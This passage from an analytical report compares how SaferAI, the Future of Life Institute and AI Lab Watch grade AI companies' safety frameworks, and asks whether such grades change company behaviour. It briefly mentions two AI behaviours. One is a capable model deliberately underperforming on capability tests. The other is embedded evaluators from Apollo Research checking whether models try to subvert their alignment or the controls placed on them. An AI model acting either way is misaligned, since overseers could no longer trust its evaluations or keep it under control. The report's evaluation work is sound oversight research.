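Anthropic's published score of 2.66 is higher than the average of its domain letters, probably because FLI rounds down when it turns an average into a letter. A score of 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), yet Anthropic's overall grade is a C+. If FLI rounds the domain grades the same way, each letter leaves out a fraction of a grade that still counts toward the total. All nine companies in the index have a published score above the average of their domain letters, which fits this explanation.

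Rounding down gives some companies a lower grade. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the index gives it a C in the main table but a C+ in one sentence of the text. xAI's overall score is 0.05 short of a passing grade.

The reviewers gave some of their reasons for the safety framework grades. They judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited its outside reviews and the officer responsible for the policy. Unlike SaferAI's grades, these apply to Anthropic's newer policy. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI lost credit because its leadership can override its safety advisory group. Meta's threat modeling impressed the panel, but Meta does not disclose its thresholds, and its board has no power over deployment.

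Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without having published a framework. The Future of Life Institute explains that reviewers gave them a little credit for signing safety commitments and for having dedicated safety teams. SaferAI rates only published frameworks, so it would have left both companies out.

### Compared with the rubric's three methods

Of the rubric's three methods (survey, Delphi study and audit), FLI's procedure is closest to the survey, but its panel of seven is much smaller than the rubric calls for, so each member has a lot of influence. If all seven grade a domain and one of them raises a company by a full letter, the domain average goes up by 1/7, or about 0.14, compared with 0.05 for a panel of 20. The overall score goes up by a sixth of the domain increase, or about 0.02 for a panel of seven. OpenAI missed a C+ by about that much, so a single reviewer grading it more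 generously in one domain could have changed its grade.

FLI says it also keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential. Confidentiality may make it easier for an academic to fail a company that funds research in their field, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether a C means that all the reviewers gave a C or that half gave a B and half a D.

None of the three raters ran a Delphi study. AI Lab Watch had a single grader, and FLI describes only one round of grading. SaferAI comes a bit closer, because its researchers kept revising scores until few disagreements remained. But they were colleagues checking a first marker's work, and a reviewer who can see a score of 50% is less likely to arrive at 25% than one who scores from scratch, as the experts in a Delphi study do.

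None of them is an audit either. FLI's survey comes closest, since it can reveal information a company has never published. But companies choose whether to answer and what to disclose, and FLI publishes the answers in full, so they're unlikely to include anything confidential. FLI also says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. An auditor could ask for the minutes of the meeting where a company approved a model, then interview the people who objected.

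## What the criticisms of grading show

Most criticisms of grading are right about what a grade leaves out, and the raters concede several of them. The grades still describe fairly well what companies have published, but there is much less evidence that they make companies behave better.

### Paper and practice

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who reads only published documents can underrate a careful company that writes little down and overrate one that ignores its own detailed framework. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the report on abilities and testing that usually accompanies a new model. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. A draft of that framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. xAI released the final version a month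 after the model, without those thresholds.

Google DeepMind complained of the opposite error when SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) both graded it that July. A spokesperson told TIME that the reports "don't take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". SaferAI's rating intentionally leaves some of them out. Stelling and colleagues chose practices that they think a company should document in public, so for them a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a reasonable way to judge a document, but a low score can't show whether the company is careless.

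By late 2026, two companies had given outsiders internal access. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". Anthropic reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators can see the material and publish their conclusions. The announcement followed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

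METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows a serious limit of the arrangement. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know how much they have to take on METR's word. One of SaferAI's criteria is whether a company promises to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve companies scored 0% on it.

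OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the pilot fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't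 be enough* (2026) also described the programme as much more restrictive than that pledge.

These projects supply much of what the rubric meant by an audit, since the evaluators work inside the companies and see confidential material. But they mostly investigate models, while the rubric's auditors would grade a framework. Apollo's findings could help a grader decide whether OpenAI's safeguards are credible, but they would be little help with the rubric's adherence criteria, such as whether each commitment has an owner or the safety staff have enough money. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to grading a framework, because those reports are now part of Anthropic's framework.

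### Credit for a promise of any quality

Stelling and colleagues concede that SaferAI's criteria reward companies for having a process, whatever its quality. For example, a company could define its capability thresholds clearly but set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also promise outside audits and then hire an auditor with little expertise or independence.

In the published scores, Anthropic earned 75% for external audit by promising a third-party review about once a year. The policy limited that review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so an auditor could approve every procedure without checking whether the safeguards worked. Google DeepMind had the highest score of the twelve companies for monitoring whether safeguards remain effective, also 75%. It earned this for saying that its safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed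 necessary" by monitoring after release. Elsewhere in the paper, Stelling and colleagues cite the same phrase as an example of wording that leaves a company too much discretion.

SaferAI's scale reduces the problem by giving less credit for vague or hedged promises. A high score therefore means at least that the company has been specific, which makes its plan easier to criticise. But a specific plan can still be bad, and Stelling and colleagues say that judging the quality of a process would require internal documents and data on whether the mitigations work.

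Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) can judge quality directly. In its July 2026 index, they praised Meta's threat modeling but called the company's treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. Reviewers could also give credit for very little. Signed commitments had helped companies with no framework, though one reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". FLI's judgements replaced a checklist that can miss bad plans, but outsiders find them harder to check.

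### When raters disagree

SaferAI's paper gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. It reports AI Lab Watch's scores as 5% for Meta and 20% for Google DeepMind (21% on the July 2025 scorecard). Judging by these scores alone, one of the two raters must be badly wrong about Meta.

Stelling and colleagues explain the gap by what each rater looked at. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modeling and more detailed ones on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary phrases. AI Lab Watch also counted things outside the framework, such as safety research, where Google DeepMind does far more. This convincingly explains most of the gap, but it doesn't make Meta's one-point lead in SaferAI's ranking meaningful. Meta is ahead by 1 point on risk identification, 6 on risk analysis and evaluation and 4 on governance, and behind by 7 on risk treatment.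 If graders had scored Meta one 25-point step lower on two criteria weighted as heavily as the pause commitment, it would have ranked below Google DeepMind.

Comparing raters on the same subject at the same time is a fairer test of disagreement. SaferAI and FLI published ratings on the same day in July 2025, and both published again that December. The table compares SaferAI's scores with FLI's grades for safety frameworks alone. SaferAI's July scores are as reported by TIME, and its December scores are as reported by Stelling and colleagues.

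| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | FLI frameworks, July 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | FLI frameworks, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D+ | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | D+ | 20% | C+ |
| xAI | 18% | D+ | 16% | D+ |

In July, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave the top two companies the same grade and the other three a lower one, and SaferAI's scores fall into the same two groups. Google DeepMind was well ahead of Meta in FLI's overall results that month, but its lead came from other domains. FLI was already using SaferAI's indicators, so the agreement between the two raters is weaker evidence than it seems.

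By December, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI disagreed about Google DeepMind's framework, although both rated the same document under the same four headings. FLI now graded it level with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, while SaferAI still scored it 13 points below OpenAI's. Google DeepMind had replaced version 2.0 of the framework with version 3.0 in the meantime, and SaferAI lowered several scores because of the change. For example, version 2.0 had named three internal councils with a role in governance, but version 3.0 referred only to an "appropriate governance function". FLI's reviewers may have valued what the new version added, such as its coverage of harmful manipulation.

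Comparing a rater's results over time can also mislead. TIME reported that between October 2024 and July 2025 SaferAI's scores rose from 0% to 18% for xAI and from 14% to 22% for Meta, but fell for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Between the two ratings, SaferAI had stopped counting anything outside the frameworks and had made its criteria more detailed, so a company with a large body of published research could lose points without doing anything differently. Some of the score changes probably did reflect changes at the companies. Campos, SaferAI's founder, attributed part of Anthropic's fall to its dropping commitments on insider threats days before it released Claude 4, and xAI did not draft a framework until February 2025.

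None of the three raters reports how often two graders agree when they score the same framework separately. SaferAI's researchers revised their scores until they mostly agreed, which removed the differences that such a figure would measure. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. Their paper gives G42's score for internal audit as 25% in one place and 10% in another.

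SaferAI could have a second person score a few of the frameworks from scratch, then compare the two sets of scores using a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A simple percentage of matching scores would not be enough, because so many of SaferAI's scores are at or near zero. If two markers each gave 0% to four in five criteria, chosen at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of all criteria from the zeros alone.

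### The graders' own commitments

Every set of criteria reflects a view of what safety requires. Soon after AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, readers objected that it penalised companies for releasing model weights openly. Its criteria seemed to allow open release if a company's risk assessment would make it stop when a model became too dangerous. But other criteria in the same category gave points for safeguards that a company can't enforce once anyone can download the model, such as checking customers' identities, so a company that sensibly released a low-risk model would still lose points.

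Stein-Perlman agreed that a credible plan to add safeguards when models became dangerous should earn credit, and that parts of his site contradicted this principle. He thought that correcting this would not change any company's score at the time. Critics also thought the site underrated large technology companies on security, where Google and Microsoft have long experience. He found this problem harder to fix, and replied that public information offered few objective ways to measure security.

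Mistral made a similar complaint about FLI in July 2026, after finishing last of nine companies. It told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. The complaint is partly fair for one of FLI's indicators, which asks whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by retraining the model. But it doesn't explain Mistral's F for safety frameworks. Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish a framework and hadn't, while Meta, which has also released the weights of many of its models, had published one.

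FLI has stronger commitments of its own than either of the other raters. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be made safe. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that FLI had recruited public figures to sign a statement against superintelligence. A company that disagrees with FLI about policy can therefore look less transparent. Reviewers may ignore the indicator, but readers can't tell whether they did.

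SaferAI's main conflict of interest is that it helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. Even if the marking was honest, the result would favour G42, because people who know the checklist tend to write a document that fits it. For example, G42 is the only company with a formal management committee for risk, and it scored 90% for this. Readers can at least check SaferAI's published reasons. Removing G42 would leave the median at 18% but lower the peer ceiling a little, since the next-best company scores 25% for a risk committee.

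A more radical criticism is that graders accept the companies' approach too readily. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a framework should estimate the total risk a company imposes on society and stop the work if that risk outweighs the benefits. They reviewed five frameworks, mostly from early 2025, and found that all five list foreseeable dangers and guard against those. They compare the task to crossing a minefield, where a plan must also allow for mines nobody can yet detect.

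Collman and colleagues argue that a test shows only the minimum a model can do, since later users may find ways to get more out of it and a capable model might deliberately underperform, but that companies write as though the result settled what the model can do. They also say companies leave out dangers they don't understand. Anthropic's policy excluded highly persuasive AI because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood", while promising to show that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues see these as incompatible, because a company that doesn't understand a danger should be very uncertain about the risk rather than treat it as small.

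They want companies to publish probabilities, including for unknown dangers, even where the numbers are guesses. A sceptic could object that guessed numbers give false precision. They reply that outsiders can at least dispute a number once it is published. This seems right about accountability, but it doesn't show that a company could produce a number good enough to act on.

Collman and colleagues start from the premise that creating superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. Someone who rejects that premise can still accept much of what they found in the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, working from ordinary risk management, scored eight of twelve companies 0% and the other four 10% on looking for unknown risks. The two groups differ in how much weight they give this failing. Unknown risks count for only 5% of SaferAI's total, so a company could ignore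 them entirely and still score 95%, whereas Collman and colleagues would consider that omission close to disqualifying.

### Do grades change what companies do?

Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung hoped that public grades would start a race to the top. The best direct evidence of such a race comes from Max Tegmark, FLI's president. In December 2025 he told Kulp that companies were taking the index more seriously, noting that four of the five American companies now answered its survey. He also said that some companies had improved, and cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. In July 2026 he told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions".

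This evidence is thin, and Tegmark has a stake in the answer. Five of eight companies answered the survey in December and five of nine in July, when Meta joined and xAI dropped out. Answering is also one of FLI's indicators, so a company can take part to improve its grade and change nothing else. The Google example is more substantial, but it concerns disclosure, and Tegmark cited no statement from Google that the index had prompted it. The companies' public replies to their grades have mostly been objections, like those from Google DeepMind and Mistral.

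Meanwhile, the commitments that would be most burdensome for companies have become weaker. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. Some of them made the pledge depend on what competitors do. According to GovAI's summary, Anthropic argues that some commitments only make sense if other companies match them, because a company that fell behind alone would make things worse for safety. GovAI adds that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing mitigations and introduced regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

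Companies also changed smaller commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. Stelling and colleagues point out that, under such clauses, a company that lowers its standards also lowers the baseline for every company that measures itself against it.

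The retreat did little to lower the companies' grades. FLI's reviewers criticised Anthropic's decision, but Anthropic's framework grade rose from C+ in December 2025 to B- in July 2026, perhaps because of the risk reports and their external review. OpenAI's stayed at C+ and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. Of the four companies' framework grades, only Google DeepMind's fell. A company watching its grade would have learned that better documentation could make up for dropping a pause commitment.

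This makes the race to the top look weak compared with commercial competition. It doesn't prove that grades have no effect, since the retreat might have gone further without them.

Legal requirements are a more likely cause of the improvements that did occur than grades are. According to the Future of Life Institute, the five companies with frameworks published and updated fuller versions as European and American compliance deadlines approached. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" in December 2025, just before the California requirements took effect. Its name and timing suggest that the company was responding to regulation rather than seeking a better grade.

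Law could also explain some of the vaguer wording, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer firm ones. It can't be the only cause, since xAI had softened its framework a month before California enacted the law. But fuller documents with weaker pause commitments are what one would expect if regulators require a framework and competition discourages its most burdensome promises.

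Researchers could look for the effect of grades more directly by checking whether later frameworks adopt the improvements that SaferAI suggested, especially ones that neither the EU nor California requires. Such changes would be much better evidence of influence than a rising score.
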